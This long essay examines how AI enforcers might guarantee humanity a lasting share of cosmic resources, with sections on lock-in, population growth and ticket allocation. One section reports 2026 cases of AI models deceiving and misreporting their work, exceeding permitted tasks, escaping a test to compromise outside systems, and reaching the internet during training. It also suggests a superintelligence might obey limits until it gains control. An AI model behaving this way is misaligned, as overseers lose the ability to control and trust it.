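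Nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once settlers had reached every available star and cosmic expansion had carried the galaxies out of contact with each other. A disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the rest. Forethought concedes that nobody would then prevent extreme suffering within a galaxy. Nobody would protect human property either, so a permanent guarantee would need nightwatchmen that stayed on.

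### Whether present AI systems keep within limits

An enforcer has to overcome obstacles to stop a violation without ever exceeding its authority. Developers already find this balance difficult with much weaker systems. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform.

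GPT-6.1 Astra had also become better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it overcome obstacles, as Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. The model sometimes used outside tools even when this could be unsafe. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause.

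On September 20, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to be offline during training reached a public chatbot through a gap in the system that translates website names into addresses. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The company then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had further precautions in place. The monitoring worked only because the model had done little damage by the time people responded.

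Mint also reports that in simulations run by the UK's AI Security Institute, the earlier GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two older OpenAI models to attack software suppliers without authorization. These tests give no reason to expect that the problem will disappear as models become more capable, although more capable models will not necessarily be worse at keeping within limits.

Several agents can also break their limits in the same incident. Digital Trends describes a larger case in which OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity test, compromised outside accounts and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. If agents from one developer tend to share faults, designs in which several AIs check each other would be less safe than they look.

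This evidence comes from commercial agents that were trained to complete tasks, not to guard a boundary above all else, and nobody claims to have proved them safe. Forethought expects that developers will eventually be able to build AI systems with provable limits, and the failures of 2026 do not show that this is impossible. Good test results would not prove a system safe either, because a superintelligence that meant to break its limits after gaining control would have every reason to obey them until then. The incidents are a stronger argument against giving enforcement to systems built with today's methods than against AI enforcement in general.

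### Keeping a rule unchanged for millions of years

Human institutions change over time because their members die and their successors interpret the rules differently. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that advanced AI could remove this source of change. They think AI-run institutions could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

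Their argument starts with storage. A computer can keep several copies of a file, compare them regularly, and correct any copy that differs from the majority. Suppose each bit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year. With five copies, the majority is wrong about a given bit only if that bit flips in at least three copies in the same year, which has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷. A rule a million bits long would have roughly a 1% chance of any uncorrected error in a billion years. With seven copies, the chance falls to about one in 30 million. Keeping the copies far apart prevents a single fire, war or exploding star from destroying them all.

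Even a perfectly preserved text can be ambiguous, so an institution could also store minds that understood what its founders meant, such as digital copies of the founders or AIs trained on their values. When a new question came up, the institution would run a copy of a stored mind and ask for its judgment, keeping the original unchanged. It could also compare working AIs with these reference minds and reset any that had drifted. Holden Karnofsky similarly argues in *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* that in a mostly digital society, whoever wanted stability could keep copies of everything important and use them to reverse any change.

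Preserving the original file would not be enough if an AI's goals were mixed up with everything else it had learned, because its behaviour could still change as it learned more. Resetting the AI would undo the change, but would also erase its knowledge of everything that had happened since. A reference mind woken after ten million years would lack that knowledge too, so it would depend on others to explain the case. Whoever chose the facts could largely determine the verdict. Briefings from AIs with opposing interests would help, unless those AIs had made a deal at humanity's expense.

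Finnveden and his co-authors claim that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could interrupt such an institution. Intelligent action is the bigger danger for a guaranteed share. Extra copies protect well against random errors, which strike each copy independently, but an attacker who found a weakness in one copy could use it against all of them. The institution would also need to remain stronger than any rival, perhaps including alien civilizations. All these methods would preserve a badly written rule as reliably as a good one.

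### Who counts as human, and what counts as a share

A rule that reserves resources for "humans" could fail without anyone breaking it. If the word covers only biological members of our species, people who upload their minds to computers might lose their claim. Once the last biological human had uploaded or died, the enforcer could release the whole share to AIs. If the word instead covers every mind descended from human civilization, AIs trained on human writing could qualify and claim the share that was meant to protect people from them.

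Gradual modification is harder to handle than uploading. Parents might edit a few genes in each generation, or one person might replace a small part of their brain with electronics every year. No single change would clearly end their humanity, but after thousands of changes the result might have little in common with anyone alive today. Under Moravec's proposal, people who made themselves much more powerful would have to give up their legal standing as humans. An enforcer would need a precise threshold to apply that rule, and people just below it would have a reason to hide their abilities.

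The claim could instead belong to particular people and follow them through any change they freely choose. Nobody would lose their claim by uploading, and an AI could not acquire one by meeting a definition of "human". The enforcer would still have to decide whether a scan was the same person as the original, and what to do when two copies both said they were the owner. The rule would also need a separate test for new people, which would partly involve deciding what limits to place on reproduction.

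A share could meet its description and still be worth little. An AI might hand over the Sun after removing most of its fuel, or leave the Earth untouched but in permanent shadow. If it owed humans one per cent of the reachable galaxies and could choose which, it could pick the most distant. Because volume grows with the cube of distance, these would all lie in the last 0.33% of the distance to the edge of the reachable universe, and settlers who reached them could never send anything home. The nearest one per cent lies within about 22% of that distance and would be far more useful to people who wanted to stay in touch.

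Drawing lots would make this kind of cheating less attractive. An AI could divide each newly settled region into a hundred parts, and a random draw would decide which belonged to humans. If the AI could not predict or influence the draw, damaging any part beforehand would, on average, reduce its own share by the same proportion as the human share. It could still make every part useless to humans without making it less useful to machines, for example by leaving no planets where humans could breathe. The rule would therefore have to specify what humans must be able to use the resources for.

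Similar problems affect the other rules a nightwatchman would enforce. A reader commenting on *AI 2040* notes that, in the scenario's space supplement, defining even torture and slavery exactly might require reflection by very advanced AI. One open question is what counts as a negative experience. An enforcer could leave such questions to AIs, but their answers would then determine how much protection humans received.

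### Who could change the rule

Nobody can foresee all these cases, which is a strong reason to let people amend the rule. Permanent rules would also preserve moral mistakes. If lawmakers in 1700 could have enforced their property laws forever, people would still own slaves. A guarantee written today might exclude digital minds that later generations would recognize as people, or set aside far too little for humans.

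An amendable rule gives powerful AIs a reason to influence whoever can amend it. If a majority of humans could give up part of the share, AIs could try to persuade, bribe or frighten a majority. Neyman wants his AI to prevent extortion in negotiations, but it would be much harder to tell when a superintelligence's honest persuasion became manipulation. Requiring everyone's consent would protect the share from a manipulated majority but would also let one person block an obvious correction.

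Voting rules could weaken human control even without manipulation. In *AI 2040*, nations would hold a majority vote, weighted by bargaining power, on which AI training practices were unsafe. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that agreements should limit what the strong can do, but this one would mainly help them use their strength with better information. If the same kind of vote decided changes to humanity's share, people who held one per cent of the resources might have about one per cent of the votes.

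Neyman's consensus requirement would prevent most hasty changes. He wants to avoid naming the United States and China in the rule because they may no longer matter in a hundred years, so someone would have to decide which powers count as major. AIs could veto improvements for humans if they counted, but counting only human governments would make those governments the obvious targets for pressure.

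The guarantee could let humans accept a larger share at any time but require several votes, held decades apart, to reduce it. Short-lived panic or bribery would then be less likely to cause a reduction, though a patient AI could wait out the delay. It could also offer an apparent increase that replaced nearby stars with a larger number of distant ones, so the enforcer would have to judge whether a proposed change was an improvement.

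An amendment passed on Earth would also take two and a half million years to reach Andromeda, and nightwatchmen there would have to confirm that the message was genuine. Anyone who could forge one might be able to change the rules in every settlement that received it. Forethought expects few urgent updates, because scientists should understand the main physical dangers before the first probes leave. It also acknowledges that cosmic expansion will eventually stop messages from reaching distant settlements. After that, people there could still change the rule if their nightwatchmen accepted local votes. Otherwise they would keep the last version that arrived.

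## How long would a fixed share support a growing population?

A fixed share of resources can still leave people poor if enough people come to live on it. This problem is called the Malthusian squeeze, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow its food supply. A guaranteed share would have to last for thousands or millions of years, long enough for population growth that looks harmless over one lifetime to become enormous.

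Suppose a fixed amount of resources R supports P₀ people at the start, and the population then grows at a steady rate g. After t years, each person has:

r(t) = (R ÷ P₀) · exp(−gt)

At 1% growth, resources per person halve every 69 years. If each person needs at least an amount m, the share lasts for T years, where:

T = ln(R ÷ (P₀m)) ÷ g

Because R is inside the logarithm, a share k times larger lasts only ln(k)/g years longer. At 1% growth, making the share ten times larger adds 230 years, and making it a thousand times larger adds 690. Slowing growth from 1% to 0.1% makes any share last ten times as long.

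Better technology has the same effect as a larger share. The population has grown about eightfold since Malthus wrote, and people have become much richer, because they learned to get more from the same land and found new sources of energy. If people eventually got a thousand times as much use out of each unit of energy, that would also allow another 690 years of growth at 1% a year, but efficiency has physical limits.

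### How far the Sun's energy would stretch

By the figures in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, people could sustainably use about a million watts of solar power on Earth for each person alive today. Shulman points out that this could run 10,000 human-sized robots per person, at 100 watts each.

A human body also needs about 100 watts, so the same energy could keep 10,000 times as many people alive if they gave up all the robots. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is about 9.2, so the population would reach that limit in about 920 years at 1% growth and about 9,200 years at 0.1%.

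The rest of the solar system has roughly two billion times as much energy, which adds only about 2,100 years at 1% annual growth. The table extends the calculation to the Milky Way and the reachable universe, assuming that people could use every star immediately and that all stars are as bright as the Sun.

| Resources added | Increase in the number of people they could support | Extra years at 1% growth | Extra years at 0.1% growth |
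|---|---|---|---|
| Earth's usable sunlight | 10,000-fold | 920 | 9,200 |
| The rest of the solar system | 2 billion-fold | 2,100 | 21,000 |
| The rest of the Milky Way | 250 billion-fold | 2,600 | 26,000 |
| The other reachable galaxies | 4 billion-fold | 2,200 | 22,000 |

At 1% growth a year, people would use up everything in the table in about 7,900 years. Light takes more than ten times that long to cross the Milky Way, so people would run short of resources well before they could reach most of the galaxy.

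People would also run short well before their share fell to 100 watts each. That figure covers only the energy a body gets from food, and crops usually turn less than 1% of the sunlight they receive into food. Feeding one person from fields therefore takes more than 10,000 watts of sunlight, before counting energy for housing, transport or medicine. With a minimum of 10,000 watts per person, Earth's sunlight would support 460 years of 1% growth instead of 920. Factories that made food from electricity could probably feed each person with less energy.

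Space could run out too. If the population grew by 1% a year, after about 500 years all the Earth's land would be as crowded as Singapore, which Shulman says has about 8,000 people per square kilometre. After 920 years, the Earth would have about 80 trillion people, with less than two square metres of land each. If growth continued until people had used all the energy in the solar system, their bodies would together weigh more than the Earth.

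### Why a growing share would not keep up

A fixed fraction of everything settled would grow as people and AIs spread through space, but it couldn't keep pace with steady population growth. In a simple model, stars are spread evenly and settlers travel outwards in every direction at a constant speed v. After t years, they have reached every star within a sphere of radius vt, and the number of those stars is proportional to t³.

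The yearly growth rate of t³ is 3t² ÷ t³, or 3/t. Settled space would therefore be growing at 1% a year after 300 years, at 0.1% after 3,000, and at 0.0003% after a million. If the population grew at a steady rate g, resources per person would rise until year 3/g and fall after that.

Faster ships or a larger fraction would not change the year the decline began. Doubling the settlers' speed would give them eight times as many stars at any given time, but a population growing at 1% a year becomes eight times as large in 208 years (ln 8 ÷ 0.01). A population that keeps growing at a constant percentage rate eventually outgrows any fraction of settled space, including the whole of it.

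The size of humanity's share makes little difference to how long it could support a growing population, even under generous assumptions. Suppose settlers travel at the speed of light, there is one star as bright as the Sun in every 250 cubic light-years (roughly the density of stars near the Sun), and each person needs only 100 watts. If humans owned everything settled, 1% annual population growth would bring them down to that minimum after about 5,200 years. If they owned 1% of it, they would reach the minimum about 500 years sooner, after about 4,700 years.

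In reality, settlers would reach new stars more slowly than in the model. The Milky Way is a disc, and near the Sun most of its stars lie in a layer only about a thousand light-years thick. Once settlers had reached the top and bottom of that layer, the number of stars they had reached would grow roughly as t², which is a growth rate of 2/t. Later they would have to cross the gaps between galaxies, and the accelerating expansion of space would eventually stop them from reaching any more galaxies.

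Average resources per person also don't show who would run short. Newly reached stars would be at the frontier, thousands of light-years from most of the people who need them. Each star system has a fixed amount of resources for the people who stay there, so the oldest settlements would become crowded first. Guaranteeing humanity a fixed fraction of all resources would not keep each person's share from shrinking.

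### Where population is heading now

Demographers expect the population growth assumed here to end this century. The population is still growing by about 0.83% a year, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations (UN) projections. Much of this growth is momentum, which occurs because large generations born when birth rates were higher are reaching childbearing age, as Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* explains.

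Birth rates have fallen from about five children per woman in 1950 to a little above two (Geruso and Spears, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, 2026). Two-thirds of people live in countries where the rate is too low to maintain the population without immigration. In 2024, the UN projected that world population would rise from 8.2 billion to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall slightly to 10.2 billion by 2100 (Scoop, *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century*, 2024). The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* put the probability of a peak this century at 80%, up from around 30% a decade earlier.

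More recent figures suggest that the world's population will peak earlier. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick fitted a model to fertility data from 236 countries and territories going back to 1950. They found that fertility had its own downward trend in 219 of them and showed no sign of levelling off in any, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). They think humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, the rate at which each generation exactly replaces itself. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that their model puts the population peak in 2056, three decades earlier than the UN projects.

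Other estimates put world fertility at about 2.2 children per woman, which could still be below replacement. The usual replacement figure of 2.1 applies to countries where almost all girls survive to adulthood. Where more girls die young, women need to have more children to keep the population constant, so the threshold for the whole world is somewhat above 2.1.

When a population shrinks, each person's portion of a fixed share grows. If fertility settled at 1.5 children per woman and the replacement rate stayed at 2.1, each generation would be 29% smaller than the last. With 30 years between generations, the resources available to each person would double about every 62 years.

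But decline, like growth, can't continue for thousands of years. A thousand years at that rate would reduce ten billion people to fewer than 150,000. Spears, Vyas and colleagues note in *Long-term population projections* (2023) that few quantitative projections extend past 2100, and they model both persistently low fertility and a recovery. Over the lifetime of a guaranteed share, whether growth ever returns matters much more than whether the population peaks in 2056 or 2084.

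### Will large families eventually dominate?

One reason to expect population growth to return is that people from large families tend to have more children themselves. If this tendency is strong enough, each generation will contain more people inclined to have large families, and fertility will rise again.

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, added this effect to the UN's projections. The UN's method assumes that once a country's fertility has fallen to a low level, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with an equation that biologists use to predict how a trait changes under selection:

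change in f over five years = (h² ÷ 6) × (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, and θ is the average size of the family a child is born into. The heritability, h², is the proportion of the variation in family size that comes from genetic differences. Collins and Page divide h² by six because they assume a generation lasts six five-year periods.

θ is larger than f because more children come from large families. If one woman has one child and another has three, the average is two per woman. But three of the four children come from the larger family, so the average child's family has 2.5 children.

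They used 0.3 for h², the middle of the 0.2 to 0.4 range found in most twin and family studies of modern populations. One of the Danish studies they cite looked at people born in 1968 and 1969. The 8.8% who had at least four siblings had 15.1% of the group's children born by the end of 1994.

Including the heritability of fertility raised projected world fertility at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21 children per woman, and the projected population in 2100 from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion. The chance that population would stabilize this century was below 5%.

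Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which makes θ exactly one child larger than f. The equation then adds 0.3 ÷ 6, or 0.05 children per woman, every five years, whatever the current level. The model therefore predicts that fertility will rise by one child per woman every century without limit, so a country with a fertility of 1.5 would reach 6.5 in five hundred years. Collins and Page warn that changes in culture or environment could make fertility rise faster or more slowly than they project.

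In *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* (2022), Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues object that the model shows fertility rising continuously in countries where it has been falling for half a century. The model has no term for how many children people want, so it cannot represent a change in that preference.

The paper gives two reasons why large families might not take over. The first is that fertility is falling in high-fertility groups too. The number of children women had by age 30 fell across the 1950 to 1989 birth years in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries. In India, it fell in all 16 groups defined by region, religion, education, and whether women lived in a city. In the United States, religious women have more children than non-religious women, but in both groups, women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer than those born in the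 1940s.

The second reason is that children from large families do not always have large families themselves. Suppose women in a high-fertility group have F daughters each, and a proportion p of those daughters also have large families. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever p × F is less than 1. A group with 1.2 daughters per woman would need to keep more than 83% of them to avoid shrinking.

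Arenberg and colleagues also work through an example in which people move in both directions between a high-fertility and a low-fertility group. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, and 80% of these daughters stay in the group. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, and 25% of these join the high-fertility group. The total population still declines in the long run, by about 1.3% per generation. But it would grow if the high-fertility group kept 82% of its daughters instead of 80%.

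The evidence so far favours Arenberg and colleagues. Collins and Richards (2012), in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*, proposed that a recent rise in rich countries' fertility began a broad return to growth, but that return has not happened. Geruso and Spears track how many children women have over their lifetimes, which avoids mistaking a change in the timing of births for a change in their number. Where this measure has fallen to a low level, it has not recovered.

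There is also little historical evidence that selection for higher fertility reverses population decline. In *How Long Will Population Fall?* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson asks why selection did not visibly reverse the long declines of ancient Greece and Rome, or the fall in fertility over the last few centuries. Collins or Page replied in the comments that the effect of heritability accumulates, so anyone who expects decline to continue has to explain how culture would keep counteracting it.

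That reply matters more for a guaranteed share than for a population forecast for 2100. A group of one million people that grew by 2% a year would reach eight billion in about 450 years. It would have to keep its birth rate high and most of its children in the group for 15 generations, which would be hard for any culture. But if the share lasted a million years, a great many groups could try, and Arenberg and colleagues accept that one might succeed.

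AI could also change how many children people want. Shulman expects robot nannies to provide excellent care at any hour for very little money, which would remove much of the work of raising a child. Others expect AI companions and entertainment to draw people away from having families. Selection would be strongest if both happened, because the people who still wanted children would face fewer obstacles to having many.

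### Very long lives

Longer lives increase the population even if the number of births stays constant. About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, the population would settle at about 10 billion if everyone lived to 80, and at 130 billion if everyone lived to 1,000. Each person's portion of a fixed share would be 13 times smaller in the second case, but it would stop shrinking once the population settled.

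If nobody died, the population would level off only if couples averaged fewer than two children. At 1.5 children per couple, each generation would be three-quarters the size of the one before, and the total would approach four times the first generation (1 + ¾ + (¾)² + … = 4). At exactly two, the population would grow by the same number of people every generation. It would eventually outgrow a fixed amount of resources, although settled space would grow much faster than the population for as long as it kept expanding as t³.

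A fixed share could run short if people stayed young for a thousand years and kept having children. Even at the slow rate of two children per couple every century, there would be one birth a year for every hundred people, so the population would grow by 1% a year if nobody died. Today's birth rates are a poor guide to this because they describe women who have only about 30 fertile years.

### Minds that can be copied

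Biological populations grow slowly because children take many years to grow up. Even the fastest-growing human communities have rarely grown by more than about 4% a year. A digital mind could be copied as an adult as soon as there was hardware to run the copy. Armstrong and Sandberg's figure for the connections in a brain is 100 terabytes, which would take less than three hours to copy at 10 gigabytes a second.

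A population grows 10,000-fold in about 13 doublings, and by a further factor of two billion in another 31. The table shows how long these doublings would take at different growth rates.

| Time for the population to double | Time to use up Earth's sunlight | Extra time from the rest of the solar system |
|---|---|---|
| 69 years (1% growth) | 920 years | 2,100 years |
| 17 years (4% growth) | 230 years | 540 years |
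| 1 year | 13 years | 31 years |
| 1 month | 13 months | 2.6 years |

The population could not grow faster than factories produced computers, so the first copies might live well while industry was expanding. Scarcity would begin once the computers used all of humanity's share. If each digital mind ran on the brain's 20 watts instead of the body's 100, the share could support about two more doublings of the population. Running the minds at a tenth of normal speed would cut their power use to roughly a tenth, which would allow about three further doublings.

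Hanson argued in a 1994 essay, *If Uploads Come First*, that copying a skilled worker would be profitable as long as the copy earned more than the cost of running its hardware, so wages would fall towards that cost. Most people might dislike copying themselves, but a few willing people would be enough, because their copies would soon be the majority. Hanson has also argued that lives on such wages could be worth living, since pleasant virtual surroundings would take very little computing power.

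If AIs do all the work and people live on a guaranteed share, falling wages matter less. But the share would still have to support more and more people. The objections to Collins and Page are much weaker when people reproduce by copying. Arenberg and colleagues found that people with large families can fail to take over a population because many of their children choose to have smaller families. An exact copy of someone who wants to make copies wants the same thing, at least at first, so p starts close to 1. Even a mild preference for more than one copy would then make the group grow.

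Copies could still change their minds as their lives diverged, and a person who had wanted to make copies might lose interest as resources ran short. But a group could test its members' preferences and copy only those who were still committed to copying, which no human community can do with its children.

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom extended the argument from population size to what future minds would be like. Minds that spent part of their resources on play, art or friendship would have less left for reproduction than minds that did not. If competition continued for long enough, the minds that spent nothing on these activities could replace the others, even if nobody wanted this. He thought that preventing it might require a "singleton", a single authority strong enough to control how the whole population evolved.

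An AI enforcer might have that strength, but protecting the outer boundary of the human share would not limit growth inside it. If every copy could claim an equal portion, one person's copies would outnumber everyone else now alive after only 33 doublings and take more than half of the share. If the original person had to support every copy from a single portion, other people would lose nothing, and only the copies would be poor.

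## How would the share be divided, sold and passed to new people?

The epilogue and space governance supplement to *AI 2040* give the most detailed recent rules for dividing humanity's share. In that scenario, AI developers solve alignment before they build superintelligence, so the epilogue covers how people should divide space among themselves rather than how to keep hostile AIs from taking it.

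The scenario's main text leaves this material out. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the AI Futures Project worried that discussing how to auction galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

### A ticket for everyone

In the epilogue, delegates with superintelligent assistants negotiate a treaty that gives everyone a claim on part of space. Some readers call this claim a ticket. If ten billion people split the reachable universe, each ticket would cover about two Milky Ways' worth of matter on average. Holders may sell their tickets for assets on Earth. The supplement considers a waiting period before sales but calls even this somewhat paternalistic. Nightwatchman AIs could enforce the claims.

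The plan also discusses reserving 10% of resources for people who behaved altruistically, and releasing space in stages: 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium, and so on.

The reward for altruism, ten per cent of the reachable matter, is about two billion Milky Ways' worth. If one person in a hundred qualified, each would get 20 Milky Ways, while an equal split of the other 90% would give everyone 1.8. With a reward about eleven times the ordinary portion, people would have a strong incentive to fake altruism, and critics expect them to learn to pass whatever test the judges used. The judges could prevent this by considering only what people did before anyone had heard of the reward, but then the reward would not encourage good behaviour.

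Settlers could mostly live as they liked, subject to universal rights, including bans on slavery and torture. In the forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one commenter objected that equal tickets would give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and secular fanatics, and that these bans would not be nearly enough to make up for it. Another replied that the obvious alternative was an all-out struggle over whose beliefs should win, and that agreements to tolerate each other had worked better than religious wars. He also doubted that many settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a few thousand years.

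AI could make dogma last much longer. Someone could tell an AI assistant to keep them faithful forever, and other believers might do the same to prove their loyalty. One suggestion in the discussion was to allow permanent commitments only from people who had some understanding of what they were giving up. A right to leave would help too, particularly for children born into a commitment their parents had made. But that right would mean little unless people who left a settlement could take some of its resources with them, because they would need something to live on elsewhere.

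One of the scenario's authors replied that people should mostly leave such questions to AIs, and that the epilogue only sketches what the answers might look like. He agreed that it could be very difficult to build AIs good enough at philosophy to answer these questions.

### What a galaxy might sell for

If people can sell their tickets, the price will determine how concentrated ownership becomes. One rough estimate from early 2026 is that an average galaxy would sell for the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today.

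The higher figure comes from valuing all the space within reach at as much as all the assets in the world, about $500 trillion. That is $25,000 for each of 20 billion galaxies the size of the Milky Way, so a person with average wealth of around $60,000 could afford two. The lower figure comes from pricing the space at 1% of the world's assets. If it sold for less, whoever held power a thousand years later would probably declare the auction unfair and cancel the sales, or shoot down the buyers' probes.

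These prices only make sense if people's savings grow as fast as the whole economy until the auction, and dilution could prevent that. They are also averages. Buyers who wanted to stay in contact with the rest of civilization would pay more for nearby galaxies, while people who planned to live traditional lives on Earth might pay almost nothing for any galaxy.

Suppose one buyer owns a thousandth of the world's assets, or $500 billion. At $25,000 per galaxy, the buyer could get 20 million galaxies, a thousandth of the total. At $250, they could get two billion, or a tenth of the total. Even at the higher price, the sale would carry today's inequality over into space, and a lower price would multiply it. The critics' main objection to the epilogue is that the wealth people happened to have when superintelligence arrived would become permanent control over most of the universe.

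A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* doubted that buyers could get more than a small minority of the tickets, because there might not be enough money on Earth. That is right if the holders value space highly. If they wanted ten times the value of everything on Earth for all their tickets, buyers could afford at most a tenth of them. But if most holders saw no use for a galaxy, a small fraction of the world's wealth could buy nearly all the tickets.

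Critics point to Russia, where in 1992 the government began giving citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the country's industry. But high inflation had left many sellers short of cash, and some of the largest fortunes came from later deals between bankers and the government.

Ticket holders would be under much less pressure to sell. In the scenario, everyone receives a "citizen's dividend" that rises with the production of computing power. *Introducing Plan A* puts it at $25,000 a year in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035. At the lowest estimated price, a ticket for two galaxies would be worth as much as $500 invested today. Even if that money grew 200-fold, as average wealth does during the 2030s in *AI 2040*, the seller would get $100,000, which is less than a month of the 2035 dividend.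 Few people would need to sell at that price, but some might do so by mistake, because nobody would have experience of what a galaxy is worth.

### Does it matter if others own far more?

Alexander thinks the fear of ending up with too little is exaggerated. He wrote *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* for well-off people in Silicon Valley who believed they had to get rich before AI made their work worthless, or join a "permanent underclass". Even if a few AI billionaires ended up owning everything, Alexander wrote, the worst case for his readers would be owning a terraformed moon in one of Dario Amodei's galaxies. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. This outcome would not require much generosity from him, because a tenth of one galaxy is about ten billion stars, more than one for every person now alive.

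Alexander calculated in *Open Thread 415* that if the economy grew 100-fold, redistributing 1% of wealth would be enough to keep people who had saved nothing as well off as they are today. If it grew a million-fold, 0.0001% would be enough. In the United States, charity now redistributes about 2% of income and the government about 25%. Anyone with $25,000 in the stock market would have $2.5 million after 100-fold growth.

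The calculation assumes that the price of land, energy and other necessities does not rise much faster than other prices, though Korinek and Stiglitz warn that it could. Alexander accepts that workers who lose their jobs early could have a very bad time before the economy has grown enough to help them. He also takes coups and rule by a few rich people seriously, but he thinks people should fight these threats to democracy and freedom directly rather than try to join the rich.

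Critics reply that, at this scale, wealth buys years of life. Bodies and computers both need usable energy, and as far as anyone knows, the universe contains a limited amount. Someone with a thousand galaxies could live a thousand times as long as someone with one. People soon stop caring about extra rooms in a mansion, but they might value each additional year of life as much as the last.

Both lives would be extremely long. The Sun will give off about 10⁴⁴ joules over its lifetime. If someone could store it all, it would power a 100-watt human body for about 4 × 10³⁴ years, and the energy from a galaxy of a hundred billion such stars would last 4 × 10⁴⁵ years. If the value of a life levels off after, say, a trillion years, the owner of one galaxy loses nothing by having fewer than someone else, but if every year counts equally, that person gets only a thousandth as much life as the richer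 owner.

Inequality could also threaten the comfortable minimum that Alexander expects. Even in rich countries, poor people still die because they are homeless or ration their medicine. The poor in Alexander's example depend on gifts and taxes, and the richest owners would have the most influence over whether these continued.

A more immediate problem is that people who expect to keep whatever they hold when superintelligence arrives have a reason to take reckless risks to get rich first and to oppose any safety measure that delays their gains. The supplement raises the similar concern that if people expect bargaining power to determine who gets what, they will spend the critical years competing for it instead of working together to reduce the danger.

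### Shares that nobody can sell

Inalienable shares would stop the rich from buying up space. Holders could use their shares, but could not sell them, borrow against them or grant thousand-year leases on them. Most countries already ban people from selling their organs, and Americans cannot sign away their future Social Security payments. A ban on selling space would also protect people from AIs that could talk them into a bad deal.

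A ban on trading shares would also prevent good deals. Someone who wanted a traditional life on Earth could not exchange a galaxy for a larger garden. Supporters of the ban expect nearly everyone to find some use for a share, even if they only mine it and send the output home.

Nothing can be sent home from most of the reachable universe. Even at the speed of light, a round trip is possible only within half the distance to its edge, a region that contains an eighth of the reachable universe. Someone who stayed on Earth and could not sell their share in the other seven-eighths would get nothing from it.

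A narrower ban could let people trade space for other space but not for assets on Earth. The person who wanted to stay at home could then swap a distant galaxy for a nearby star, but today's billionaires could not use their money to buy galaxies. Either ban would be hard to enforce. A holder could keep the title to a galaxy but promise to follow someone else's instructions in return for an income, so the enforcer would have to decide when such a promise amounted to a sale.

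### Leaving most of space for later

Critics also suggest leaving most of space unallocated for now. In one version, people would divide everything within 1,000 light-years of Earth and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell to a later competition or civic process. At one star per 250 cubic light-years, the first region would contain at most 17 million stars, or about one for every 500 people. People not yet born would have a say in how nearly everything else is divided, and people could correct mistakes from one round in the next.

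The shells would need some adjustment so that each round covers a similar number of stars. There would be 16.5 million shells between Earth and the edge of the reachable universe, and the Andromeda galaxy would be in roughly the 2,500th. Most of the shells before it would contain almost no stars.

The supplement's 10% steps do this, but the waits could be very long. If each date were ten times as far away as the one before, the tenth release would come in ten billion years. By then, cosmic expansion would have put most of the galaxies we can reach now beyond the reach of anyone setting out from Earth. Settlers would have to get there much earlier and look after the territory for owners not yet chosen.

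People who received resources in an early round could use them to win later rounds, for example by enhancing their minds. Critics accept that the rules would have to correct for this advantage. Giving everyone an equal portion in each round would avoid a contest, but the groups that had grown fastest since the last round would receive the most.

### Who pays when a family grows?

How new people affect each person's share depends on the rules. In a simplified example, two families each start with two adults and 100 units of resources, or 50 units per person. One family always has two members, while the other doubles every generation, to 4, 8 and then 16. Each generation completely replaces the one before, and the families' combined resources stay at 200 units.

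| Rule | Each member of the growing family, third generation | Each member of the steady family, third generation | Who bears the cost of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal redivision among everyone alive | 11 | 11 | Everyone |
| Inheritance from parents only | 6.25 | 50 | Children in the growing family |
| Fund that gives each child 25 | 25 or nothing | 25 or nothing | The first generation, then children born after the fund runs out |
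| Tradable birth permits | 50, but the family cannot double unless it buys permits | 50 | People who want more children than their permits allow |

With equal redivision, the 18 people in the third generation each get about 11 units. The steady family's total has fallen from 100 to 22, although its size has never changed. The growing family's total has risen from 100 to 178. Its members are each poorer than their great-grandparents, but the family has gained 78 units from its neighbours by growing. Drexler rejected constant redistribution for this reason, though it does ensure that no child starts life with less than any other.

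If children can inherit only from their parents, as Drexler preferred, the steady family keeps 50 units per person, while the growing family's share falls to 6.25 units per person. Nobody has to limit births, and the neighbours lose nothing. But the growing family's children end up with less, though they had no say in how many brothers and sisters they have. After ten generations, each member of the growing family would have about a thousandth of what a member of the steady family has.

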